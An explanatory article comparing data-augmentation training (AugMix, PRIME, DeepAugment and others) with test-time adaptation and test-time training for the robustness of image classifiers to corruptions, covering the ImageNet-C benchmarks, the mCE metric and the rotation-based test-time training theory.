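# Test-time training versus training with data augmentation for corruption robustness in image classifiers

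## What is corruption robustness, and what are the two ways to get it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog", "dog" or "truck". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a score for every label. Training adjusts the network's parameters over many labelled photographs until the highest score usually falls on the right label. Corruption robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when pictures are noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. These corruptions degrade the picture without changing its correct label, so a foggy photograph of a frog should still be labelled "frog".

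People cope quite well with this sort of damage, but classifiers trained only on clean photographs do not. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the field's usual benchmark. It correctly classified about 76% of clean test photographs and 39% of corrupted ones. Researchers have two broad remedies. In augmentation training, engineers train the network on deliberately altered copies of its training images before deployment and then leave it fixed. In test-time adaptation, a procedure adjusts the network during use, based on the unlabelled images that arrive.

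### Why the label survives and the activations do not

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that the images a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training images. When they don't, the mismatch is called distribution shift. In one kind, covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the relation between an image x and its label y, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then has to label cartoons. Its online chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* contrasts covariate shift with concept shift, where the definition of the label changes.

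Corruptions fit the definition well but not perfectly. The assumption holds as long as the image determines the label, as it does under mild blur. Under the heaviest noise, an image may no longer contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, and neither training nor adaptation can recover accuracy lost for that reason.

A simple model of how images arise helps explain what goes wrong inside the network. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) treat an image as the product of an underlying scene (a frog, with its shape and pose) and a set of imaging conditions (lens, lighting, weather). Most of the network's layers turn the image into features, and the final layer predicts the label from those features. If the conditions change, the same frog yields different features, but the final layer still works only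 with the old ones. They call this a measurement shift and use a corrupted frog image as an example. In a measurement shift, restoring the old features is enough to restore accuracy. It would not be enough if "desk chair" meant a different-looking object in the new images, because the network would then need features it never learned.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that corrupted images pushed the activations of a 20-layer network outside the range that training images had produced. For example, a channel (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer) that responds to fine edges will give high values all over a noisy image and very low ones in a foggy image. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any they had in training. Schneider and colleagues argue that much of the shift is a change in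 means and variances, which would make it fairly simple. Most of these networks already contain layers that control those two quantities.

One of the forms of test-time adaptation that needs the least compute replaces the statistics stored in a network's batch normalisation layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced these layers in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. Each layer replaces an activation a with (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its channel and ε is a small constant for numerical stability, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses stored values estimated from the training set, so that its prediction for one image does not depend on the others in the batch. These values describe clean images and do not match corrupted ones. Group normalisation, from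 Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, stores no such values. It divides the channels of a single image into groups, 32 by default, and computes a mean and variance within each group, both in training and in use. Its accuracy therefore barely depends on batch size. With two images per processor in training, ResNet-50 had 24.1% error on clean ImageNet photographs with group normalisation and 34.7% with batch normalisation, although with 32 images per processor batch normalisation was half a point better. Layer normalisation, common in the newer transformer networks, is group normalisation with a single group. Networks that use group or layer normalisation have no stored statistics to replace, so this form of adaptation does not work on them.

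### Two benchmarks and one rule

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of artificially damaged images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains 75 damaged versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities each. The photographs span 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C applies the same process to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnails in ten classes. The corruptions fall into four families, each with one extra corruption that researchers may use for tuning.

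| Family | Test corruptions | Held-out corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Papers differ slightly in how they group corruptions and how many they test. *Larger is not Better*, a survey by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), classifies brightness as "digital", so family averages from different papers may not match. Nado and colleagues test on all 19 corruptions, while most others use 15.

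Severity matters much more. Corruptions range from barely noticeable at severity 1 to very damaging at severity 5, where adaptation has much more accuracy to recover. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10-C for Tent, a method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. Tent raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 56.5% to 81.4% at severity 5. Some papers report only severity 5 and others average over all five levels, so comparing their results directly can make the wrong method look better.

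The benchmark's 15 test corruptions are meant to represent unforeseen damage, so models must not train on them. Cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise are allowed, and anyone who does train on the test corruptions should say so clearly. Hendrycks and Dietterich set this rule because earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. A network fitted to the test corruptions would therefore look far more robust than it is.

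The rule no longer works for the largest recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a model trained on them has already seen most of the corruptions that are meant to be new to it. A high score may then reflect exposure rather than robustness. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Models' scores vary widely on this benchmark, whereas they had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The best models matched or beat the best human participants. The problem does not affect networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, which most comparisons of the two methods use.

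### Mean corruption error

The usual summary score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, on the same corruption. For corruption c, with E(s, c) as the model's error rate at severity s and A(s, c) as AlexNet's:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

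The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 test corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Averaged over severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, while ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly 70.9% and 32.2%. ResNet-50's corruption errors are therefore 70.9 / 88.6 = 80% and 32.2 / 56.5 = 57%. On a benchmark with only these two corruptions, its mCE would be 68.5 and its plain average error about 52%. Cutting its error on either corruption by ten points would lower the plain average by five points. The mCE would fall by almost nine points if the gain were on brightness and by less than six if it were on noise, because dividing by AlexNet's smaller brightness error makes each point there count for more.

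mCE measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, so it differs from the percentage of images the model gets wrong. On the full benchmark, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a plain error of 60.8%. A model can also score above 100, as the small network SqueezeNet does at 104.4. To measure how far a model falls from its own clean accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich use relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its better mCE came from higher clean accuracy, and it lost at least as much accuracy as AlexNet when the images were corrupted.

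### What each remedy has to work with

With data augmentation, engineers can train a network for days on altered copies of a labeled, clean training set. AugMix, for instance, blends several randomly altered versions of each image. The engineers can't see the corruption that the network will face later, so they have to hope that the alterations they chose prepare it well enough.

Unlike data augmentation, test-time adaptation can use the actual corruption, which is present in the incoming images. But it has no labels for those images, and often no access to the original training set, which may be private or too large to ship. It therefore needs a signal that does not depend on labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method of the same name, distinguishes methods that need only a trained model and the test images from test-time training, which also requires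 changes to the original training. In the best-known form of test-time training, the network also learns during its original training to predict how far an image has been rotated, then continues training on that side task with the test images.

Adjusting a network on foggy test images arguably conflicts with the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions, even though it uses no labels. Schneider and colleagues answer that the original way of testing, which handles each image separately and carries nothing over to the next, understates what a model could do in many real settings. A sandstorm lasts for thousands of video frames, and dirt on a factory camera stays until someone wipes it off. They propose reporting adapted scores alongside unadapted ones. That seems right, provided readers understand that the unadapted score measures how well a model handles corruption without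 warning, while the adapted score measures how well it does after adjusting to some corrupted images.

### How many test images, and in what order

Test-time adaptation methods differ widely in how much corrupted data they have to work with before predicting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts methods by the test data available at that point. In episodic adaptation, the model adapts to a single image or one small batch, then returns to its original state, so one batch has no effect on the next. In online adaptation, batches arrive in a stream, each is used once, and the model keeps its changes as it goes. In full-set adaptation, the method has the whole unlabelled test set and can go over it many times before predicting. Papers often call this "offline" adaptation, but "full-set" is clearer because "offline" also describes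 training before deployment.

The same network with the same method can score quite differently across these settings. When Schneider and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's stored batch-normalisation averages with averages computed partly or wholly from corrupted images, its mCE fell from 76.7 without adaptation to 71.4 with a single image, 65.0 with eight and 62.2 with all 50,000. Wang and colleagues measured Tent's plain error on ImageNet-C at 44.0% with online adaptation and 42.3% with full-set adaptation. A gap of that size can reverse the ranking of two competing methods. Su, Xu and Jia (2022) complained in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* that confusion over such settings had already led to unfair comparisons.

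Besides the number of images, a paper has to state when the model is reset and how the test images are ordered. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 and resets the model whenever the corruption changes. It calls this "episodic", but methods that update the network keep their changes from batch to batch within each corruption, so in the terms above they adapt online, with resets. Resetting this way requires knowing when the corruption changes, and a car isn't told when fog has changed to snow. The standard protocol described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) runs the corruptions one after another without resets. Both protocols present one corruption at a time. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) separates "mild" tests, with one corruption per batch and well-shuffled classes, from "wild" tests, with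 single images, mixed corruptions or a changing balance of classes.

An augmentation-trained network needs none of this information. It gives the same answer for a picture whether that picture arrives alone or among 50,000 others. Comparing it with a model adapted on the full test set therefore gives the adapted model a lot of extra data. That may be reasonable for a hospital archive that can wait a day for its labels, but the comparison doesn't show how well the adapted model would work in a camera that must decide on the first frame.

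### Recovered share

A gain of ten points means one thing to a network that has lost forty and another to a network that has lost twelve. Recovered share puts the gain on the scale of the loss:

recovered share = (adapted accuracy − unadapted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − unadapted accuracy)

In a made-up example, an ordinary model, trained on clean images with at most random crops and flips, scores 90% on clean images, 50% on corrupted ones, and 80% on corrupted ones after adaptation. It has recovered 30 of the 40 points it lost to corruption, or 75%. A model trained with augmentation also scores 90% on clean images, but 76% on corrupted ones before adaptation and 83% after. It has recovered 7 of 14 points, or 50%. The second model has the lower recovered share but the higher final accuracy on corrupted images, so the recovered share is of little use without the final accuracy.

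The recovered share is also unstable when corruption reduces accuracy only slightly. If accuracy is 90% on clean images, and 88% on corrupted images before adaptation and 87% after, the recovered share is −50%, even though adaptation lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. All three accuracies have to come from the same network, and the two corrupted ones from the same corruptions at the same severity. An mCE can't replace any of them because it has been divided by AlexNet's errors.

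## How does training on altered images make a classifier robust, and where does it stop?

Augmentation training does little good if the network memorises the alterations it sees. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blame such memorising for earlier experiments in which networks trained on one distortion stayed fragile to others. In response, they proposed a method, also called AugMix, that creates a new random mixture of mild alterations each time a training image comes up, which leaves the network little to memorise.

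### AugMix step by step

The ingredients are simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways or posterising it (cutting the number of colour levels). Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's test corruptions, including brightness and contrast changes and any noise or blur. For each training image x, AugMix does the following:

1. It makes three copies and passes each through its own chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, which gives x₁, x₂ and x₃. Where an operation has an adjustable strength, that is random too.
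2. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. It blends that average with the original, using another random weight m between 0 and 1: x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 with fresh random choices to get a second altered image.

The three weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and m from a Beta distribution. At the default settings, every combination of weights and every value of m is equally likely. Mixing several short chains with the original image adds variety while keeping the subject recognizable. Longer chains would be a simpler way to add variety, but after many operations a picture of a frog may no longer look like one.

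AugMix also changes the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let p be the network's predicted probabilities for the original image, and p₁ and p₂ its predictions for the two altered ones. The loss is

L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

where L is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label and λ sets how much the second term counts. That term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree. With M = (p + p₁ + p₂) / 3 as their average,

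JS(p; p₁; p₂) = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

and KL(p‖M) is the sum over all labels of p · ln(p / M). Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both altered copies. The divergence is then about 0.05. If the altered copies get only 0.1, it rises to about 0.33, and if all three predictions agree it is zero. The correct label enters the loss only through the original image. The altered copies affect training by pushing the network to give the same answer for all three.

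Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. The ordinary model misclassified 26.9% of corrupted images. Passing each training image through one random chain cut the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 14.7%. Mixing without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method, with both, gave 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from random variety, with smaller contributions from mixing and the consistency loss. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of different training images, raised the error to 13.3%.

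On ImageNet-C, AugMix cut a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. The 80.6 is higher than the 76.7 usually reported for this network because Hendrycks and colleagues trained their own baseline. Differences of a few points between papers can come from the training schedule alone, so comparisons within one paper are safest.

### Other sources of variety

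AugMix depends on a short list of hand-picked operations, while DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), alters images with a second neural network. DeepAugment takes a network that turns one image into another, such as one built to sharpen or compress pictures, and randomly distorts its weights. Passing the training photographs through this network produces oddly altered versions that keep their labels.

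Stylised training, often called SIN after the Stylized ImageNet dataset, repaints photographs in the style of other pictures, typically paintings. A repainted elephant loses its skin texture, so the network has to recognise it by its shape. In the AugMix experiments, the method lowered mCE from 80.6 to 73.3 but raised clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. *PixMix* (2021) mixes training images with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are images generated to show what a network responds to. It aims to improve several safety measures at once, including how well the network estimates its own uncertainty.

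Adversarial noise training, or ANT, searches for the noise that does the most harm. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, train a small noise generator alongside the classifier. With θ for the classifier's parameters and φ for the generator's, the two solve

min over θ, max over φ, of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

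where δ is noise from the generator, scaled to a fixed size. The generator adjusts the noise to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier adjusts itself to lower it. In each batch, half of the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator and 20% get noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier does not lose its robustness to older noise. In the basic version every pixel's noise is independent. A variant that lets neighbouring pixels share noise did better on snow, which also forms small clumps.

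PRIME replaces the hand-picked list with three mathematical families of alterations. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, use random filters, which change the balance of fine and coarse detail, along with smooth random displacements of the pixels and smooth random changes of colour. Within each family they draw from the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the least biased one that meets the limits they set on strength and smoothness. They chose those limits by eye, as the strongest distortion that left the content recognisable. PRIME then mixes chains of these alterations much as AugMix does. Modas and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

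| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 38.1% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 55.0% | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment + PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% | 51.3 |

Each method on its own also raised clean accuracy a little. The combinations lowered it by less than a point while raising accuracy on corrupted images by 20.0 and 21.8 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, PRIME lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

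Training time on that subset was 1.20 times the ordinary time for AugMix and 1.27 times for PRIME. Modas and colleagues did not time DeepAugment, which requires two large image-to-image networks and can't produce its images on the fly during training. They also dropped the consistency loss for PRIME on full ImageNet to save computation. That loss can add a lot of training time because the network has to process three versions of every image. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) measured 2.1 to 2.7 times the ordinary training time for NoisyMix, a later method that uses the loss. None of these methods slows prediction after deployment.

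### Why it helps with corruptions the network never saw

Ordinary training teaches the network to label the training photographs correctly, but a slightly altered photograph can still get a different label. Training with augmentation teaches it to give the same label across a neighbourhood of altered versions of each photograph. If a corrupted image falls inside that neighbourhood, it should get the right label too, even though the network never saw that corruption in training.

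*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) turns this idea into a theory. Training ends at a minimum, a setting of the parameters where the loss is low. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The paper shows that a small change to the input has the same effect on the network's output as some small change to its parameters. So if augmentation keeps the loss low on every image within some distance of each training image, the network also ends up at a flatter minimum. The paper then derives an upper limit on the error on shifted images, which is the sum of the loss on the augmented training images, half the divergence between the training and test distributions, and a term that shrinks as that distance grows. Augmentation cannot reduce the divergence term, which for heavy corruption may be so large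 that the limit guarantees nothing.

The theory requires the augmentation to have some chance of producing every image close to the original. Yoo and Yoon checked this by measuring how far altered images lie from their originals. On small CIFAR images, AugMix produced many close ones and PixMix a few, while DeepAugment and a stylisation method called StyleAug produced almost none. Only AugMix and PixMix reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C, from the ordinary model's 30.5% to 15.2% and 10.6% respectively. The error was 31.9% with DeepAugment and 30.5% with StyleAug. On ImageNet, DeepAugment did produce close images, and it cut the error from 69.4% to 56.7%.

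Closeness seems to be a better predictor of whether an augmentation helps than of how much it helps. PixMix produced fewer close images than AugMix but did better on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced almost equal shares of close images, but AugMix barely changed the error in this experiment, which used a smaller network (ResNet-18) and only 50 epochs of training.

Yoo and Yoon also use closeness to predict which augmentations combine well. An augmentation that produces no close images should gain a lot from a partner that does, and little from one that doesn't. On CIFAR-10-C, adding AugMix cut DeepAugment's error from 31.9% to 15.0%, while adding StyleAug cut it only to 24.8%. These results fit the prediction, but AugMix alone had already reached 15.2%, and combining it with StyleAug raised its error to 19.0%. On CIFAR-100-C both combinations were worse than AugMix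 alone. Closeness therefore helps predict which weak augmentations a partner will improve, but is much less useful for predicting whether the pair will beat its better member. It also doesn't obviously explain the large gain from combining DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet, where both already produce close images.

The type of alteration used in training also seems to matter. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks, each on one basic type of alteration, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped a lot, while colour changes did not help. None of the networks had trained on blur, but overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect that looks much like motion blur.

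To test this more widely, they needed a measure of similarity. They described each alteration t by its average effect on the features in the last hidden layer of a trained network:

f(t) = average over images x of [features(t(x)) − features(x)]

The minimal sample distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the closest f among 100,000 sampled augmentations. Networks were trained on all 512 subsets of nine basic operations, and each network's error was compared with this distance. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so smaller distances usually went with lower errors, though brightness was an exception.

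Using the closest sample rather than the average one was important. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. A few similar examples are apparently enough to keep error low, which helps explain why broad methods work. Each random mixture resembles few corruptions, but over a whole training run, many corruptions will have some mixtures close to them.

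Another explanation concerns frequency. Any change to an image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequency) to stripes one pixel wide (high frequency). Hendrycks and colleagues added these patterns to the CIFAR-10 test images one at a time. The ordinary model handled low frequencies, but its error exceeded 80% on high ones. The AugMix model did as well on low frequencies and far better on middle and high ones. Ordinary networks apparently rely on fine detail that noise easily destroys, and AugMix makes them rely on it less. This fits the large gains on noise and the smaller ones on fog, but AugMix's biggest gain on ImageNet-C was on contrast, which is not a fine-grained change. Frequency is therefore probably part of the similarity explanation, not a separate one.

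### Where the benefit stops

If similarity drives the gains, they should fade on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. The evidence on noise is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on a fixed set of distortions did not become robust to others. Rusak and colleagues, however, matched the best previous ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C by adding Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength to half of each training batch. Robustness also improved on corruptions other than noise. They note that the earlier study had used far stronger noise, so training on one type of noise can transfer to other corruptions if its strength is right.

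Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran a more direct test on handwritten digits. Their benchmark has 15 corruptions, chosen from a pool of 31. A small network trained on clean digits was right 99.2% of the time on clean digits and 91.2% on average across the benchmark. They then trained it further on corrupted digits in three ways:

| Further training on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean digits only) | 91.2% |
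| All 31 corruptions except the one in the test | 92.6% |
| All 31 corruptions | 97.6% |
| Only the corruption in the test | 99.2% |

These averages include the clean digits as a sixteenth condition. Training on the tested corruption nearly solved the problem, whereas training on the 30 others gained only 1.4 points. That gain came entirely from shifted digits, where accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, presumably because rotating, shearing and scaling also move parts of a digit around. Average accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell from 93.1% to 92.5%, and on digits with an inverted stripe down the middle it fell from 91.5% to 75.4%. MNIST is a toy problem and the augmentation was crude, with none of AugMix's mixing, but the experiment shows that training on many corruptions may help little with a new one.

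Mintun and colleagues ran the corresponding test on photographs. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C by a measure like the one above, among them sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a network with only standard augmentation would find the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as the old one. They also made the selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The average errors for a ResNet-50 were:

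| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| SIN | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Every method still beat standard training, but by a smaller margin. AugMix's advantage shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3 and ANT's from 9.3 to 3.8. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random patches of an image, lost the most, dropping from 8.8 points to 1.1. On the CIFAR-10 version, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, while standard training's error was about 27% on both benchmarks.

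The gains also vary widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Other robust networks that did not depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new benchmark, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore partly reflects how closely the training alterations resemble its 15 corruptions. I expect an augmentation method to keep roughly half of its advantage on unfamiliar corruptions, with broad methods keeping more than narrow ones.

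### What work of 2025 and 2026 has added

The best recent results on small images come from adding generated images to the training set. Siedel and colleagues add a million images generated by a diffusion model. They repaint some of the synthetic and original images in the style of paintings and apply TrivialAugment, which picks one simple random operation per image. The repainted synthetic images score much worse than the plain ones on the standard measure of image quality, but they work better for training. Siedel and colleagues think this is because generated objects have realistic shapes but slightly wrong textures, which the repainting replaces.

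With long training and some further augmentation on the CIFAR datasets, this approach reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix, the previous leader, scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C at both training lengths and at most 72.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The gain was much larger on TinyImageNet-C, a 200-class benchmark of small photographs, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to about 50%. Training took 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as usual.

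Adding Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered the score on CIFAR-100-C by 2.5 points, and adding AugMix's consistency loss lowered it by 0.8. The transfer problem also remains, because in a shorter training run on CIFAR-100 the method gained 23 points over the baseline on the usual corruptions but 15 on the dissimilar ones. That ratio is better than most of the 2021 methods had on ImageNet, although the datasets differ. Siedel and colleagues did not test the method on full-size ImageNet.

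Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, refine part of the network rather than alter the training images. They found that features become less stable under corruption from layer to layer, so they work on the first stage, where corruption first affects the features. During the first few epochs of training, their method compares the output of that stage's filters on clean and corrupted versions of the same images. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least and replaces the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the ones it kept. Normal training then continues. The method adds about 0.01% to training time in the epochs where it is active and does not slow prediction.

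This lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, and from 72.8 to 68.1 when the network also trained with AugMix. Clean accuracy fell by just over a point both times. On ImageNet-C-bar, the network trained without AugMix improved from 79.4 to 78.2, but the AugMix network got slightly worse, from 74.8 to 75.4. The refinement takes little computation and adds to the gains from augmentation on familiar corruptions, but it doesn't solve the transfer problem either.

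For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, these refinements have not outperformed the older combinations. Yang and colleagues' network reached an mCE of 61.5 even with a modern training recipe, while a network trained with DeepAugment and PRIME reached 51.3 in 2021. The 2021 network still classified only 59.9% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 75.5% of clean ones.

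## How does test-time training work, and what did its experiments show?

Test-time training trains a network on the corrupted image it is about to classify, whereas augmentation training prepares the network in advance. The image has no label, so the network trains on a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answers a program can generate. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses rotation prediction. A program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. Detecting that a horse is upside down requires features that pick out legs, a head and the ground. If training on the rotation of a noisy horse image makes those features work again despite the noise, the network may also label the horse correctly.

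### One trunk with two branches

The network is Y-shaped. Its early layers form a shared trunk, with parameters θₑ, which splits into two branches of almost identical design. The main branch (θₘ) predicts the label, and the side branch (θₛ) predicts the rotation angle. In the 26-layer ResNet that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the trunk is the first two of three groups of layers. In their 18-layer ResNet for ImageNet, it is the first three of four.

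Before deployment, the network learns both tasks together from clean, labelled images. Training minimises the average over these images of

Lₘ(x, y; θₑ, θₘ) + Lₛ(x; θₑ, θₛ)

where Lₘ is the usual classification loss for image x with label y, and Lₛ is the same kind of loss for the four possible angles. The result already works as a classifier. Earlier research had found that learning rotation alongside the labels makes a network somewhat more robust even if it then stays fixed, so Sun and colleagues used this jointly trained, fixed network as one of their baselines.

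When a test image x arrives, the method makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotates them and updates the trunk to predict the angles better:

θₑ ← θₑ − η ∇Lₛ(x; θₑ, θₛ)

The step size η is 0.001, the learning rate from the end of the original training. After ten such steps, the unchanged main branch labels the image using the adjusted trunk. The method then restores the original parameters before the next image, so the adaptation is episodic and each prediction draws on a single test image.

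The online version takes only one gradient step per image but keeps the updated weights for the next one. By the thousandth foggy image, the trunk has had a thousand small updates on fog. The model labels each image as it arrives, so early images benefit much less than later ones.

Both versions use group normalisation instead of batch normalisation, because a batch of copies of one picture gives poor estimates of the means and variances that batch normalisation needs. When the online version used batch normalisation, those errors built up over thousands of steps until the method stopped working.

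### When a step on rotation helps with the label

Getting better at predicting rotations does not necessarily make a model better at classification, but Sun and colleagues give a condition under which one training step on rotation helps both. Let gₘ and gₛ be the gradients of the main (classification) loss and the side (rotation) loss with respect to the shared parameters. A gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so a small step against gₛ also lowers the main loss if the two gradients are less than 90° apart, meaning that their inner product gₘ·gₛ is positive.

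The theorem assumes that the main loss is convex and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, and that neither gradient is longer than G. If gₘ·gₛ > ε for some positive ε, then one step of size η = ε/(βG²) lowers the main loss. Smoothness gives

Lₘ(θ − ηgₛ) ≤ Lₘ(θ) − η gₘ·gₛ + ½βη²‖gₛ‖²

Substituting the bounds and the chosen η shows that the loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). The original proof uses convexity, but this inequality does not need it, which helps because the loss of a deep network is not convex. However, the guarantee covers only one step on one image, and the standard version of test-time training takes ten steps.

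An example with two parameters shows both outcomes. Suppose the trunk consists of two numbers, a and b, both currently 1. For a certain image the main branch outputs a + b = 2, but the correct answer is 4. The side branch outputs a = 1. Each loss is half the squared error, so the main loss is 2 and its gradient is (−2, −2). Now take one step of size 0.5 on the side task, once with a correct side answer of 2 and once with a correct side answer of 0:

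| | Side answer is 2 | Side answer is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Side gradient | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Inner product with main gradient | 2 | −2 |
| (a, b) after the step | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Side loss | 0.5 → 0.125 | 0.5 → 0.125 |
| Main loss | 2 → 1.125 | 2 → 3.125 |

When the side answer is 2, both branches' predictions start too low, so raising a corrects both. When it is 0, the side prediction starts too high and the main prediction too low, so correcting one makes the other worse. The side loss falls by the same amount in both cases, and it is the only loss available at prediction time, so there is no way to check whether an update helps or harms the main prediction. The result also depends on step size. With a side answer of 2, a step of size 2 would bring the main loss to zero, but any step larger than 4 would leave it higher than before.

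Sun and colleagues checked the condition on their CIFAR-10 network, using all 15 corruptions at all five severities. Across these 75 test sets, the average inner product correlated with the improvement in error at 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. This is strong evidence that gradient alignment matters in real networks, but nobody could run this check during deployment because computing gₘ requires the true labels.

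In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) call this theory "intuitive but shallow", although Sun helped develop it. They object that it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a side task that happens to have the right gradients, without explaining why any particular task should have them.

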